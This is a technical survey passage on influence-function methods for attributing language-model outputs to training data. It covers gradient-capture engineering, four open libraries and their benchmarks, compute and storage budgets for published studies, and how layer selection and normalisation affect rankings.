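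The fit takes a lot of computation even on data that a GPU has already loaded. For one 512-token sequence and the example layer, adding up the covariances takes about 146 billion multiplications, twice as many as the forward and backward passes through the layer take. In step 3, building the sequence's gradient and then rotating it takes about 1,400 billion multiplications. Rotating each token's input and output gradient first, then combining them, gives the same matrix with about 180 billion.

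### Recovering the gradient of each sequence

Step 3 needs a separate gradient for every sequence, because the square of a sum is not the sum of the squares. Scoring also needs separate gradients, but ordinary training code never produces them. To compute a linear layer's gradient, the software stacks the inputs of all tokens in the batch into one matrix and their output gradients into another, then multiplies the two, which sums the gradients of all the sequences. If one sequence has a gradient of 3 for some weight and another has −1, the result is 2, and the two values can't be recovered from it.

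Running one sequence at a time would avoid this but would make poor use of the GPU. Hooks like those in LogIX solve the problem by capturing the layer's inputs and output gradients while both are still arranged by sequence. The library then multiplies them together separately for each sequence. In the design described in the Bergson documentation, the backward hook can first apply a random projection. The same hook can then send the gradients either to a component that writes them to an index or to one that compares them with the queries immediately.

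The summed gradient that training code normally computes is then unnecessary. A linear layer takes three large multiplications per batch: one for the forward pass, one for the gradient at its inputs, and one for the summed gradient of its weights. Kronfluence and Bergson avoid the third by freezing the weights, and dattri-LLM has a capture mode that skips it. On a 410-million-parameter model, Liu and colleagues found that computing it made attribution 7% to 19% slower and used up to 4.5 gigabytes more memory. LogIX has to compute it for every layer it tracks.

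Hooks can also introduce errors that are easy to miss. Many training programs use gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding intermediate results and rerunning parts of the forward pass when the backward pass needs them. A naive forward hook would record the same inputs twice. But if the model uses a layer twice in one pass, both records are genuine and must be kept. dattri-LLM matches each repeated forward pass to its backward pass and keeps separate records for each use of a layer. It treats a batch as finished only after the backward hooks have run for every layer used.

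### Keeping the factors or building the matrix

After the hooks have run, the library can keep each sequence's inputs and output gradients as factors or multiply them into a full gradient matrix. The factors take up less space when the number of tokens satisfies

$$T<\frac{MP}{M+P}.$$

For the 4,096 × 16,384 matrix, the limit is 3,276 tokens per sequence. After projection to 64 × 64, it drops to 32 tokens, so a library should usually store full-sized gradients as factors but build the matrix for projected ones.

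The faster choice also depends on the number of queries. For the same layer and 512-token sequences, comparing factors takes about 5.4 billion multiplications per 512-token query. Building the training gradient matrix takes 34 billion, but each comparison then takes 0.07 billion. Building the matrix therefore takes fewer multiplications in total from about seven queries, or from around 130 if each query has 32 tokens. These figures assume that the query matrices already exist and fit in memory.

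Liu and colleagues tested dattri-LLM's automatic choice between building the matrix and using the factors, again on a 410-million-parameter model, with one query and sequences of 32 to 2,048 tokens. Always building the matrix was 16% to 50% slower for sequences of up to 512 tokens, and at 32 tokens it needed 4.8 times as much memory. Always using the factors was about 17% slower at 2,048 tokens. The automatic choice was at most about 3% slower than the faster option.

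### When the model does not fit on one GPU

If the model fits on a single GPU, the simplest approach is distributed data parallelism (DDP), in which every GPU has a full copy of the model and processes different sequences. In training, the GPUs average their gradients after each batch to keep the copies identical. Attribution can skip this step because it doesn't change the weights. The hooks work as they do on one GPU because they run before any averaging.

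Larger models need fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), in which each GPU permanently stores only a fraction of every layer's weights. Just before a layer runs, the GPUs exchange the missing parts so that each has the whole layer. Each GPU processes its own sequences, then discards the parts it received. The hooks therefore still capture complete inputs and output gradients, even though no GPU holds the complete model.

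Liu and colleagues report that hooks attached directly to the weights do not run under FSDP, so dattri-LLM uses a signal at the end of the backward pass to detect when a batch is finished. Each GPU writes its gradients to its own directory, and the library merges the directories' lists of contents when someone reads the index.

FSDP saves memory but requires a lot of communication. With four GPUs and a 111-billion-parameter model in half precision, each GPU permanently stores about 55 gigabytes of weights and must receive the other 167 gigabytes for every forward pass, and usually again for the backward pass. Larger batches spread this communication over more sequences but need memory for the additional inputs and gradients.

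The table shows what the GPUs have to exchange at each stage, apart from the weights of a sharded model.

| Stage | Exchange between GPUs |
|---|---|
| Adding up covariances | Totals for each layer, once if every GPU keeps its own |
| Computing eigenvectors | Nothing during the computation, then the finished eigenvectors |
| Fitting eigenvalues | One total per weight, once |
| Preparing queries | The finished query gradients, once |
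| Scoring or storing training gradients | Nothing until the program merges the results |

The last stage usually processes the most data, and it can be split across GPUs almost perfectly. Quirke and colleagues point out that several groups of GPUs can each hold one sharded copy of the model and process different parts of the dataset without communicating with each other. In their scaling test, they collected gradients for 10 million tokens on up to 16 A100 GPUs. For a 12-billion-parameter model, they gave each of two machines its own copy, sharded across that machine's eight GPUs. This avoids sending weights over the network between the machines, which is usually slower than the connections inside one.

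### Four open libraries

The four main libraries differ mostly in what they compress and when.

| | LogIX | Kronfluence | Bergson | dattri-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training gradients | Projected and stored | Recomputed at full size | Stored or recomputed, projected or full | Stored or recomputed, projected or full |
| EK-FAC factors | Projected | Full size | Full size | Projected or full size |
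| Sharded models | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Kronfluence suits a researcher who has one set of queries and wants results close to the original method. Bergson covers the widest range of methods, including MAGIC and TrackStar. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that develops Bergson, advertises runs on several machines with models of more than 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues showed how dattri-LLM can record gradients during training with three widely used training libraries.

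Published accounts disagree about whether LogIX can shard a model. Liu and colleagues say it cannot, but Kronfluence's introductory page from 2024, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Influence Functions with (Eigenvalue-corrected) Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, lists FSDP among the features LogIX is compatible with. Liu and colleagues ran the software, so their account carries more weight, but it is worth testing sharding before using LogIX with a large model.

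Kronfluence's size limit is even less clear. The same page lists Llama 3 8B as supported, but Ruis and colleagues, who wrote their own code, said in the same year that Kronfluence could not handle more than about 1 billion parameters. Quirke and colleagues completed EK-FAC runs at 14 billion parameters on a machine with eight A100s, while Liu and colleagues ran out of memory at 7 billion on four H200s. This may be because Quirke and colleagues replaced Kronfluence's own sharding function, which they found failed on models with frozen weights. Batch size, precision and the number of GPUs also affect the limit, so a single figure for the largest supported model is of little use.

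In mixture-of-experts models, the feed-forward layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. Recent versions store all the experts' weights together instead of in separate linear layers. Quirke and colleagues found that Bergson and Kronfluence do not track the experts in such models, so the scores would leave out a large part of the weights. For layer types it doesn't recognise, dattri-LLM can record only the gradient of the whole batch, so getting a separate gradient for each sequence requires batches of one sequence.

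### The dattri-LLM benchmark

Liu and colleagues, who wrote dattri-LLM, benchmarked all four libraries, and the K-FAC speeds given earlier for LogIX and dattri-LLM come from that benchmark. They used eight Qwen models with 0.5 to 110 billion parameters and four H200 GPUs. Each run scored 512 Wikipedia sequences of 512 tokens against one query, or four queries for the two largest models. They tested plain gradient dot products, K-FAC and EK-FAC, with 64 × 64 projection where the library supported it. Each library used the largest batch it could complete. The table gives EK-FAC speeds in training sequences per second, and a dash means that the library ran out of memory or could not split the model.

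| Model size | dattri-LLM | LogIX | Bergson | Kronfluence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 337 | 49.9 | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| 3B | 116 | 25.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 7B | 83.9 | 24.2 | 0.5 | – |
| 14B | 38.6 | 12.2 | – | – |
| 32B | 16.1 | 6.9 | – | – |
| 72B | 7.2 | – | – | – |
| 110B | 5.6 | – | – | – |

Averaged across all methods and projection settings, dattri-LLM was 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. It was the only library to complete K-FAC and EK-FAC on the two largest models.

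The much larger gaps with Bergson and Kronfluence in the table are mostly because those two libraries fitted full-sized curvature factors, while dattri-LLM and LogIX fitted factors for the projected gradients. For one feed-forward matrix in the 3-billion-parameter model, the full-sized factors have 148 million numbers and the projected ones have 12,288. At 110 billion parameters, full-sized factors for the feed-forward layers alone would take about 2.8 terabytes in full precision, five times the combined memory of the four GPUs. The result for that model therefore doesn't show that full-sized EK-FAC is feasible at this scale.

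The short runs exaggerate the gaps further because the measured time includes fitting the curvature, which a real study does once for millions of sequences. On the 3-billion-parameter model, Bergson needed about 512 seconds for EK-FAC and 12 for dot products, so nearly all the EK-FAC time went into curvature. The dot-product speeds are a better guide for a long scan, since scoring a sequence takes the same work with either method once the query is ready. With dot products, dattri-LLM processed 186 sequences per second, Kronfluence 64, Bergson 43 and LogIX 35.

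A smaller test by Liu and colleagues supports this reading. They ran every library with the same batch size on a 410-million-parameter model and one A40 GPU. With full-sized factors, dattri-LLM was 1.2 to 2.1 times as fast as Bergson and 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as Kronfluence. The advantage also shrinks as models grow. For dot products on the 110-billion-parameter model, dattri-LLM processed 6.9 sequences per second and Bergson processed 4.9.

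dattri-LLM does not always use the least memory. The next table shows the memory needed for EK-FAC with a batch size of one. Figures marked with an asterisk are estimated totals for four GPUs, and the others are for one.

| Model size | dattri-LLM | LogIX | Bergson | Kronfluence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 12.9 GB | 8.2 GB | 90.8 GB | 73.7 GB |
| 7B | 28.5 GB | 17.8 GB | 440 GB* | – |
| 32B | 122 GB | 69.8 GB | – | – |
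| 110B | 476 GB* | – | – | – |

LogIX needs less memory than dattri-LLM for every model in the table that LogIX can run. For dot products on the 110-billion-parameter model, Bergson used 354 gigabytes and dattri-LLM used 476.

Liu and colleagues also tested how projection affects accuracy. They trained three models on 512 short sequences, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out one sequence each time and keeping everything else the same. The table shows the average rank correlation between dattri-LLM's EK-FAC scores and the measured changes in loss on 64 queries, along with the time to score all the queries on one B200 GPU.

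| Model | Projected to 64 × 64 | Full size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.699 in 15 s | 0.664 in 17 s |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.420 in 50 s | 0.434 in 447 s |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.303 in 126 s | 0.402 in 3,444 s |

Each correlation covers only 50 sequences, so the differences for the two smaller models probably mean little. On the 7-billion-parameter model, projection made the calculation 27 times faster but lowered the correlation by about a quarter. The drop could be larger on the 110-billion-parameter model, where the projection discards far more of each gradient. Liu and colleagues measured only speed and memory at that size.

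## What complete studies cost in compute and storage

A benchmark on a few hundred sequences mostly measures setup time. In a complete study, most of the time goes into passes over millions of sequences, so the total time depends on how many times the researcher has to repeat them.

### A cost model

Let $F$ be the GPU-hours needed to fit the curvature, $N$ the number of training tokens searched, $c$ the GPU-hours needed to compute gradients for one token, and $K$ the number of query batches. If the program recomputes the training gradients for every batch, the study takes

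$$C_{\text{recompute}}=F+K\,c\,N.$$

If the program stores them, it makes one gradient pass and then reads the index once per batch. Let $r$ be the GPU-hours needed to read and score the stored gradients for one token of text, and $H$ the price of the disk space, converted into GPU-hours. The study then takes

$$C_{\text{store}}=F+c\,N+K\,r\,N+H.$$

The two totals are equal when

$$K^{*}=\frac{cN+H}{(c-r)N}.$$

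For their index of a billion tokens, Choe and colleagues report speeds that imply 59 GPU-hours of logging and 1.8 hours for each scan with 256 queries. If we ignore disk space, the break-even number of query batches, $K^{*}$, is 1.03, so storing the index takes slightly more GPU time than recomputing it if there is only one batch, but less if there are two or more.

If the queries arrive slowly, the cost of disk space raises $K^{*}$. At the cloud prices quoted earlier, keeping the 3.5-terabyte index for three months costs as much as 57 A100-hours and raises $K^{*}$ to about 2. Keeping it for a year raises $K^{*}$ to about 5. The size of the corpus does not affect $K^{*}$, because the gradient pass, the scan and the disk space all grow in proportion to it.

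$K$ is the number of query batches, and memory limits how many queries fit in each batch. Chang and colleagues used 5,415 queries. If memory held 100 compressed query gradients at a time, a shared-pass study of the same queries would need 55 passes over the corpus, even if the researcher had written every query in advance.

The formula assumes that both routes have the same $F$ and $c$. In practice, storing looks better than it does under the formula, because a recomputing pass also has to compare every training gradient with every query and usually comes with a full-sized EK-FAC fit.

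### The 6,500-fold speed-up

The best-known figure for the advantage of a stored index is Choe and colleagues' speed-up of almost 6,500 times over EK-FAC. It depends on their estimate that EK-FAC would need 11,300 A100-hours. EK-FAC scored only four queries at a time, so 256 queries would need 64 passes over the billion tokens, each taking about 178 hours at the measured speed.

Grosse and colleagues had already avoided most of these passes by compressing the query gradients. Choe and colleagues don't mention this compression when they describe the baseline, and the memory figures suggest that they didn't use it. One full-sized query gradient for the feed-forward layers of Llama 3 8B takes 11.3 gigabytes in half precision. Four of them take 45 gigabytes and the model's weights take another 16, which accounts for most of the 75 gigabytes the program used. Compressed to rank 32, a query gradient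 takes only 0.11 gigabytes, so memory would not have limited the program to four queries.

All 256 compressed query gradients would take 29 gigabytes of memory. LoGra's logging run used 23 gigabytes with one sequence per batch, so a single pass shared by all 256 queries should fit on the same GPU.

The benchmark doesn't include such a pass, but its other measurements allow a rough estimate. For a 512-token sequence, the forward and backward passes through the model take about 7.7 trillion multiplications. Comparing the sequence with 256 rank-32 queries takes about 7.4 trillion more, which almost doubles the arithmetic. Preconditioning the 256 query gradients adds less than 1%. If the gradients took as long as in LoGra's run with one sequence per batch, the forward and backward passes would take 81 hours and the complete shared pass about 160 hours. If the gradients took as long as in the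 EK-FAC run, the complete pass would take about 360 hours.

EK-FAC also needs fitted curvature factors, but fitting them doesn't require the whole billion tokens. Ruis and colleagues fitted them on 100,000 documents of 512 tokens each, which would take about 42 hours at the speeds that Choe and colleagues measured.

The table compares the three methods in A100-hours. The middle row is the estimate above, not a published measurement.

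| Method | Before the first query | First 256 queries | Total | Each further 256 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, four queries per pass | 42 | 11,300 | 11,300 | 11,300 |
| EK-FAC, one shared pass (estimate) | 42 | 160–360 | 200–400 | 160–360 |
| LoGra | 59 | 1.8 | 61 | 1.8 |

The 6,500-fold figure covers only the scoring phases. With logging included, LoGra is about 185 times as fast as the published baseline for the first 256 queries, but only three to seven times as fast as a shared pass. The advantage over a shared pass grows with more queries, because LoGra processes each further batch of 256 in roughly a hundredth of the time.

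LoGra is therefore faster from the first batch. A researcher with a single set of queries might still recompute the training gradients to save disk space or for accuracy, since LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC in the retraining tests. At the same cloud prices, a few hundred GPU-hours cost about $1,000 to $1,500, which may be reasonable for keeping the gradients exact.

Li and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2 may overstate EK-FAC's compute time in the same way. EK-FAC took 7 hours to fit the curvature and 20 hours to score 487 queries against 232,585 sequences. With its smallest projection, LoGra took 15 minutes to run the same sequences through the model and save their gradients. All 487 full-sized query gradients would take about 80 gigabytes in half precision, which fits on the H200 GPU Li and colleagues used. The 20 hours therefore suggest either many repeated passes or slow software.

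### Building LoRIF and EOGP indexes

LoRIF and EOGP shrink the index, but they still require computing a gradient for every training sequence. Li and colleagues timed how long it took to build LoGra and LoRIF indexes for 2.2 million fine-tuning examples on OLMo-3-7B with one H200, and for 3.8 million on Apertus-70B with two. The table gives elapsed hours. The curvature step covers the inverse matrices for LoGra and the truncated SVD for LoRIF. All the LoRIF indexes store rank-1 factors.

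| Model and method | Shortening factor | Gradient pass | Curvature step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, LoGra | 128 | 67.5 h | 13.5 min | 68 h |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF | 128 | 67.5 h | 2 min | 68 h |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF | 16 | 70 h | 2 h | 72 h |
| Apertus-70B, LoGra | 512 | 180 h | 18 min | 180 h |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF | 256 | 185 h | 30 min | 186 h |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF | 64 | 195 h | 5 h | 200 h |

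The gradient pass takes at least 97% of the time in every row, so on large models the choice of compression hardly affects how long an index takes to build. The choice matters much more on GPT-2, where gradients take little time. A LoGra index with a shortening factor of 8 took 37 minutes to build, while the most accurate LoRIF index took 6 hours, 5 of them for the SVD.

Li and colleagues also calculated how many batches of queries LoRIF needs before its faster scoring makes up for the extra building time. They divided the extra building time by the time saved per batch:

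$$K^{*}=\frac{P_{\text{LoRIF}}-P_{\text{LoGra}}}{L_{\text{LoGra}}-L_{\text{LoRIF}}},$$

where $P$ is the building time and $L$ the time to score one batch. For OLMo-3-7B with a shortening factor of 16, LoRIF takes 4 hours longer to build and saves 312 seconds per batch of 1,000 queries, so it breaks even after about 46 batches. On Apertus-70B, the smaller LoRIF index breaks even after 25 batches and the larger one after 295, or 295,000 queries. Few studies will ask that many. The better reasons to choose the larger index are its higher tail-patch score and its smaller size compared with LoGra's. The most accurate GPT-2 index never breaks even against LoGra, because both building and scoring take longer.

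Heo and colleagues timed EOGP and LoGra on one B200 GPU, using examples of about 500 tokens. The building times include computing gradients, projecting them and writing the results to disk, but not loading the model or fitting EK-FAC. The last column is EOGP's time per sequence multiplied by a million.

| Model | EOGP, per sequence | LoGra, per sequence | EOGP's PCA step, once | EOGP, a million sequences |
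|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.056 s | 0.058 s | 4.5 min | 16 h |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.100 s | 0.132 s | 8.9 min | 28 h |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.147 s | 0.166 s | 11.1 min | 41 h |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.247 s | 0.278 s | 18.4 min | 69 h |

EOGP is slightly faster than LoGra even though it fits its directions to the data. However, Heo and colleagues timed the gradients on 40 documents and the later steps on batches of about 11,000, then added the results instead of running these builds from start to finish. A long run could be slower if the disks cannot keep up.

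EOGP also needs temporary disk space. Between its two projection stages, the program saves 262,144 numbers for each of the 32-billion-parameter model's 448 weight matrices. This takes 235 megabytes per sequence, about 2,000 times the size of the final code, or 2.6 terabytes for a batch of 11,000 sequences. The program can reuse this space for the next batch.

For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the papers report similar times for building an index on three generations of GPU. LoGra took about 0.11 seconds per sequence on an A100, 0.11 on an H200 (with sequences of up to 1,024 tokens instead of 512) and 0.13 on a B200. The newer GPUs can do several times as much arithmetic per second, so the software or the disks probably limited these runs. Better engineering could make building an index considerably faster without changing the method.

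### Budgets of the main studies

The table covers the six main studies. A dash marks a missing figure, and "FF" stands for feed-forward layers. GPU-hours on different hardware are not directly comparable.

| Study and model | Weights covered | Data searched and share of training data | Queries | Hardware | GPU-hours | Stored index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, up to 52B | FF | At least 10 million sequences (5.1 billion tokens) for most analyses, a small sample | Fewer than 100 | – | – | None |
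| Ruis and colleagues, 7B and 35B | FF | 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens), share – | 100 per model | – | – | None |
| Choe and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | FF | 1 billion tokens, under 0.01% | 256 in the speed test | One A100 in the speed test, up to four elsewhere | 59 to log, 1.8 to score | 3.5 TB |
| Chang and colleagues, 8B | All except token embeddings | 365 million passages (160 billion tokens), 100% | 5,415 | – | – | 95.7 TB |
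| Li and colleagues, Apertus-70B | Attention + FF | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, cut to 512 tokens, no pretraining data | 1,000 | Two H200s to build | 372–400 to build | 0.36–1.4 TB |
| Heo and colleagues, OLMo 2 32B | Attention + FF | 1,000 fine-tuning examples | 100 | One B200 for timing | 69 per million sequences | 116 KB per sequence, plus 481 GB shared |

Chang and colleagues are the only ones in the table who searched a complete pretraining corpus. They could do so partly because they trained the model themselves on 160 billion tokens, a corpus about 94 times smaller than the 15 trillion tokens Choe and colleagues report for Llama 3. The two studies that used exact training gradients searched only samples.

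Li and colleagues included every example in the fine-tuning set, but cut each one to at most 512 tokens for Apertus-70B and 1,024 for OLMo-3-7B to limit the time needed to build the index. OLMo-3-7B was fine-tuned on long worked solutions, so its index probably leaves out the later steps of many of them.

Without reported GPU-hours, it is hard to plan a similar study, but LoGra's benchmark gives a rough guide. Computing gradients for an 8-billion-parameter model takes 178 A100-hours per billion tokens at the slower speed above and 81 at the faster one, before comparing the gradients with many queries. If the time grows in proportion to model size, Ruis and colleagues' scan would take about 300 to 600 A100-hours for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1,500 to 3,200 for the 35-billion-parameter one, including the inner products for 100 queries. Grosse and colleagues' scan of 10 million sequences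 on 52 billion parameters would take about 2,700 to 5,900 A100-hours, plus the inner products.

These estimates agree with Ruis and colleagues' remark that document gradients, not the curvature, were the bottleneck. At Choe and colleagues' speeds, fitting the curvature for the 7-billion-parameter model would take about 40 hours, much less time than the scan.

At LoGra's logging speed, Chang and colleagues' gradient pass would take about 9,500 A100-hours, or $38,000. A gradient pass takes about two thirds of the arithmetic of one training epoch, because attribution doesn't need the summed weight gradients. Chang and colleagues trained their model for two epochs, so building the index took at least a third as much arithmetic as training.

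### A corpus of 15 trillion tokens

Chang and colleagues note that the compute for every part of their method grows linearly with the size of the model and the dataset. This makes it easy to extrapolate to a corpus the size of Llama 3's. The table assumes a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the storage per sequence that each study used. Each sequence is 512 tokens long, except for TrackStar, whose passages averaged about 440 tokens. The last column gives the time to read the whole index once at 3 gigabytes per second, the fastest rate in Li and colleagues' tests.

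| Scheme | GPU-hours before the first query | Disk space | One reading of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pass for 256 queries | Curvature fit only, then 2.4–5.3 million per batch | Almost none | – |
| LoGra | About 890,000 | 53 PB | 4,900 h |
| TrackStar | About 890,000 | 9 PB | 830 h |
| LoRIF, shortening factor 16 | About 890,000 | 9.3 PB | 860 h |
| EOGP, 2,048 coordinates per matrix | About 810,000 | 1.7 PB | 160 h |

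(The figure for EOGP is in B200-hours and the others are in A100-hours, with LoGra's logging speed standing in for TrackStar's and LoRIF's.)

A shared pass would cost roughly $10 million to $21 million per batch of queries. Building any of the indexes would cost about $3.5 million at the A100 price and take 1,000 GPUs about five weeks. For a model the size of Apertus-70B, Li and colleagues' timings imply at least 2.8 million H200-hours.

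Better compression mainly reduces the cost of storing and searching the index. At the same cloud prices, storing LoGra's 53 petabytes would cost about $1.1 million a month, while storing EOGP's 1.7 petabytes would cost about $37,000. A research group could spread the EOGP codes over 100 disks and read them all in less than two hours. But Heo and colleagues have only tested these codes on ranking 1,000 candidates, and this search would involve about 29 billion.

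Using text search to select candidates avoids computing gradients for the whole corpus. With 10,000 candidates per query, computing the training gradients for 256 queries takes about 78 A100-hours, however large the corpus is. Random sampling also fixes the amount of computation in advance, but the one billion tokens that Choe and colleagues searched would be only 1/15,000 of this corpus.

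## How layer choice, normalisation and accuracy tests affect the results

Three of the six main studies saved work by scoring only the feed-forward layers, and one did so by truncating long examples. Several methods also rescale each gradient before comparing it. Whatever compression is used, these choices can change which sequences rank highest, and different accuracy tests give different results for how much the choices matter.

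### Scoring only some layers

EK-FAC treats each weight matrix separately, so the influence score is a sum with one term for each matrix $\ell$:

$$s(z)=\sum_{\ell} g_{q,\ell}^{\top}\,(G_\ell+\lambda I)^{-1}\,g_{z,\ell}$$

Leaving out a layer removes its terms from the influence score and leaves the other terms unchanged. The ranking of sequences stays roughly the same if the missing terms are small, or if they are highest for the same sequences as the remaining terms.

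Grosse and colleagues found that, on average, layers at all depths contribute roughly equally to influence. Layers near the input and output favoured sequences that share wording with the query, while the middle layers favoured more abstract connections. Scoring only the last few layers would save the most computation, because the backward pass could stop early, but it would probably favour shared wording.

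The more common shortcut is to score only the feed-forward layers. This mainly reduces memory use, disk space and the work of fitting the curvature. It doesn't shorten the backward pass, because gradients still have to pass through the attention layers to reach earlier feed-forward layers.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, measured how much accuracy this shortcut loses. They trained a tiny language model, with about 1.2 million feed-forward weights and 0.4 million attention weights, on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. For each of ten queries, they ranked 500 candidates with several methods and compared the rankings with those from conjugate gradient, a slow iterative solver. The table gives each method's average Spearman correlation with the conjugate gradient rankings and its time to score one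 query, excluding the about 70 minutes needed to fit EK-FAC.

| Method | Correlation | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, all layers | 0.612 | 3.6 s |
| EK-FAC, feed-forward layers only | 0.523 | 2.6 s |
| LiSSA | 0.518 | 1.25 h |
| Gradient dot product | 0.219 | 5.8 s |

Bao and colleagues conclude that the attention layers hold 25% of the weights but contribute only 14.5% of the total influence. However, 14.5% is the relative drop in rank correlation from 0.612 to 0.523, which doesn't measure a share of influence. If the attention terms ranked the candidates in the same order as the feed-forward terms, removing them would leave the correlation unchanged, however large they were.

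They still recommend leaving out attention for large models, because it reduces computation and keeps the scores useful, and they cite earlier work that locates factual knowledge mainly in the feed-forward layers. The table partly supports this recommendation, since leaving out attention does much less harm than leaving out curvature. But the speedup was modest, at 26% for scoring and only 2% for fitting the curvature. In a standard transformer layer, with four square attention matrices and feed-forward matrices four times as long on one side as on the other, attention has a third of the weights but only 22% of the EK-FAC factors. The evidence also comes from one very small model, whose scores were compared with a reference that approximates the same formula, not with the results of retraining.

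### Leaving out curvature or normalisation

TrackStar divides each preconditioned gradient by its length, a step called unit normalisation, which makes the score a cosine similarity. Chang and colleagues tested this step by adding TrackStar's corrections one at a time. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model and 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. "Optimiser scaling" means dividing each gradient entry by its typical size during training, which is itself a simple curvature correction.

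| Corrections | Normalised | MRR | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.064 | +0.35% |
| None | Yes | 0.266 | +0.65% |
| Optimiser scaling | Yes | 0.300 | +0.71% |
| Curvature matrix | Yes | 0.290 | +0.85% |
| Both | Yes | 0.295 | +0.87% |

Normalisation accounts for most of the improvement in finding sentences that state the fact. Its effect was even larger on C4, where passages can be up to 2,048 tokens long. With optimiser scaling but no curvature matrix, the dot product had an MRR of 0.003 and a tail-patch score of +0.04%. Normalising the same gradients raised the MRR to 0.252 and the tail-patch score to +1.95%.

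The plain dot product fails on C4 because it favours long passages. A passage's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so many weak matches can outweigh a few good ones. Suppose each token's gradient has length 1. A relevant sentence of 20 tokens, each with a dot product of 0.05 with the query, scores 1.0. A barely relevant passage of 400 tokens, each with a dot product of 0.005, scores 2.0 and ranks higher. If the token gradients point in unrelated directions, their sums have lengths of about 4.5 and 20. Normalisation divides each score by the corresponding length, giving 0.22 and 0.10, so the relevant sentence ranks first.

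Repetition can still raise a passage's score after normalisation. Suppose a sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the query and appears next to unrelated text whose gradient is equally long. The whole passage then has a similarity of about 0.21. If the sentence appears ten times, its gradient makes up most of the passage's gradient, and the similarity rises to almost 0.30. Chang and colleagues found such passages among TrackStar's results. When they traced the model's incorrect prediction that "Présent" is an English word, the third result was a web page that repeats over and over that an entry is only available in English and other languages.

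A large damping constant can also remove the curvature correction, even when the program computes the matrix. When $\lambda$ is much larger than the eigenvalues of $G$, the inverse $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$, so the score is close to a rescaled dot product. Bao and colleagues saw this when they traced facts in BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters. At a damping of $10^{-4}$, their EK-FAC scores were little better than gradient dot products at finding the sentences that state each fact. At $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-8}$, their method beat all the alternatives they tested.

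### Normalisation changes the question

The original score estimates how much one more copy of a sequence would change the completion. A normalised score estimates how much the sequence would change the completion if every sequence had the same effect on the model's overall training loss.

To see this, give sequence $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, which shifts the model's weights by $\delta=-\epsilon\,G^{-1}g_z$ (leaving out damping). Near a minimum, this raises the overall training loss by

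$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}G\,\delta=\tfrac12\,\epsilon^2\,g_z^{\top}G^{-1}g_z.$$

For this increase to be the same for every sequence, $\epsilon$ has to be proportional to $1/\sqrt{g_z^{\top}G^{-1}g_z}$. The effect on the query is then proportional to

$$\frac{g_q^{\top}G^{-1}g_z}{\sqrt{g_z^{\top}G^{-1}g_z}}.$$

The denominator is the length of the half-whitened training gradient, so this score differs from the normalised score only by a constant that depends only on the query. Chang and colleagues note that earlier work had introduced the same quantity under the name "relative influence".

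The original and normalised scores can rank sequences in opposite orders. If sequence A has an original score of 0.10 and a gradient length of 5, its normalised score is 0.02. If sequence B has an original score of 0.03 and a gradient length of 0.5, its normalised score is 0.06. Someone deciding which sequence to delete should choose A, because deleting it would change the completion more. Someone looking for text specific to the query may prefer B, because A probably affects many other outputs. Normalised scores also shouldn't be added up to predict the effect of removing a group of sequences, because they don't reflect the size of each sequence's effect.

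It is therefore surprising that normalisation improved the tail-patch score, which measures the change in the answer's probability without limiting side effects. Chang and colleagues conclude that normalisation must also remove noise, because passages with large gradients raised the answer's probability less than their scores predicted. The test itself may also have contributed, because their optimiser, Adafactor, usually caps the size of each update. If the cap applied here, a long passage's larger gradient would have added little to its effect.

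Normalisation can also favour very short sequences. When Sindlinger and colleagues traced facts in a model trained on Wikipedia, 22% of the sentences ranked in the top ten were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these mentioned one of the right names. The researchers attribute this to normalisation, because a single name makes up much more of the gradient in a short fragment than in a full sentence.

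### One correction factor for a whole sequence

TRAK's collapse on 19.6 million sentences, where its MRR was only 0.001, shows how much a small detail can matter. Instead of the loss, TRAK takes the gradient of $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. To convert the result back into an effect on the loss, the chain rule requires multiplying by

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial f}=-(1-p).$$

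An image classifier needs only one factor per example because it makes one prediction, but a language model predicts every token and needs a factor for each. TRAK instead uses a single factor for the whole sequence, multiplying its score by 1 minus the average probability.

For example, suppose a sequence has one uncertain token with $p=0.5$ and one almost certain token with $p=0.999$. The correct factors are 0.5 and 0.001 (ignoring the minus sign). TRAK uses about 0.25 for both, which gives the almost certain token 500 times too much weight relative to the other. Ordinary text contains many predictable tokens, so this error can let tokens the model had almost nothing left to learn from dominate the gradient.

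Chang and colleagues got an MRR of 0.122 when they applied the factor to each token, but only 0.001 when they applied it to each sequence. The function $f$ itself did not cause the low scores, since it reached an MRR of 0.293 with a separate factor for each token, optimiser scaling, a curvature matrix and normalisation, compared with 0.295 for the ordinary loss.

### Samples, truncated sequences and isolated tokens

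Searching a random sample of the training set does not change the score of each sampled sequence, provided that the curvature matrix is the same, but the top ten in the sample can differ from the top ten in the full set. Sindlinger and colleagues searched 5 million of the 146 million sentences in their larger training set, or about one in 29. The ten highest-scoring sentences in such a sample would typically be scattered through about the top 300 of the full set.

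A sample can still be good enough for studying common patterns. Sindlinger and colleagues cut their sample of grammatical examples from 5 million sentences to 500,000 while keeping the same proportion of relevant sentences. The share of relevant sentences in the top ten changed by at most four percentage points.

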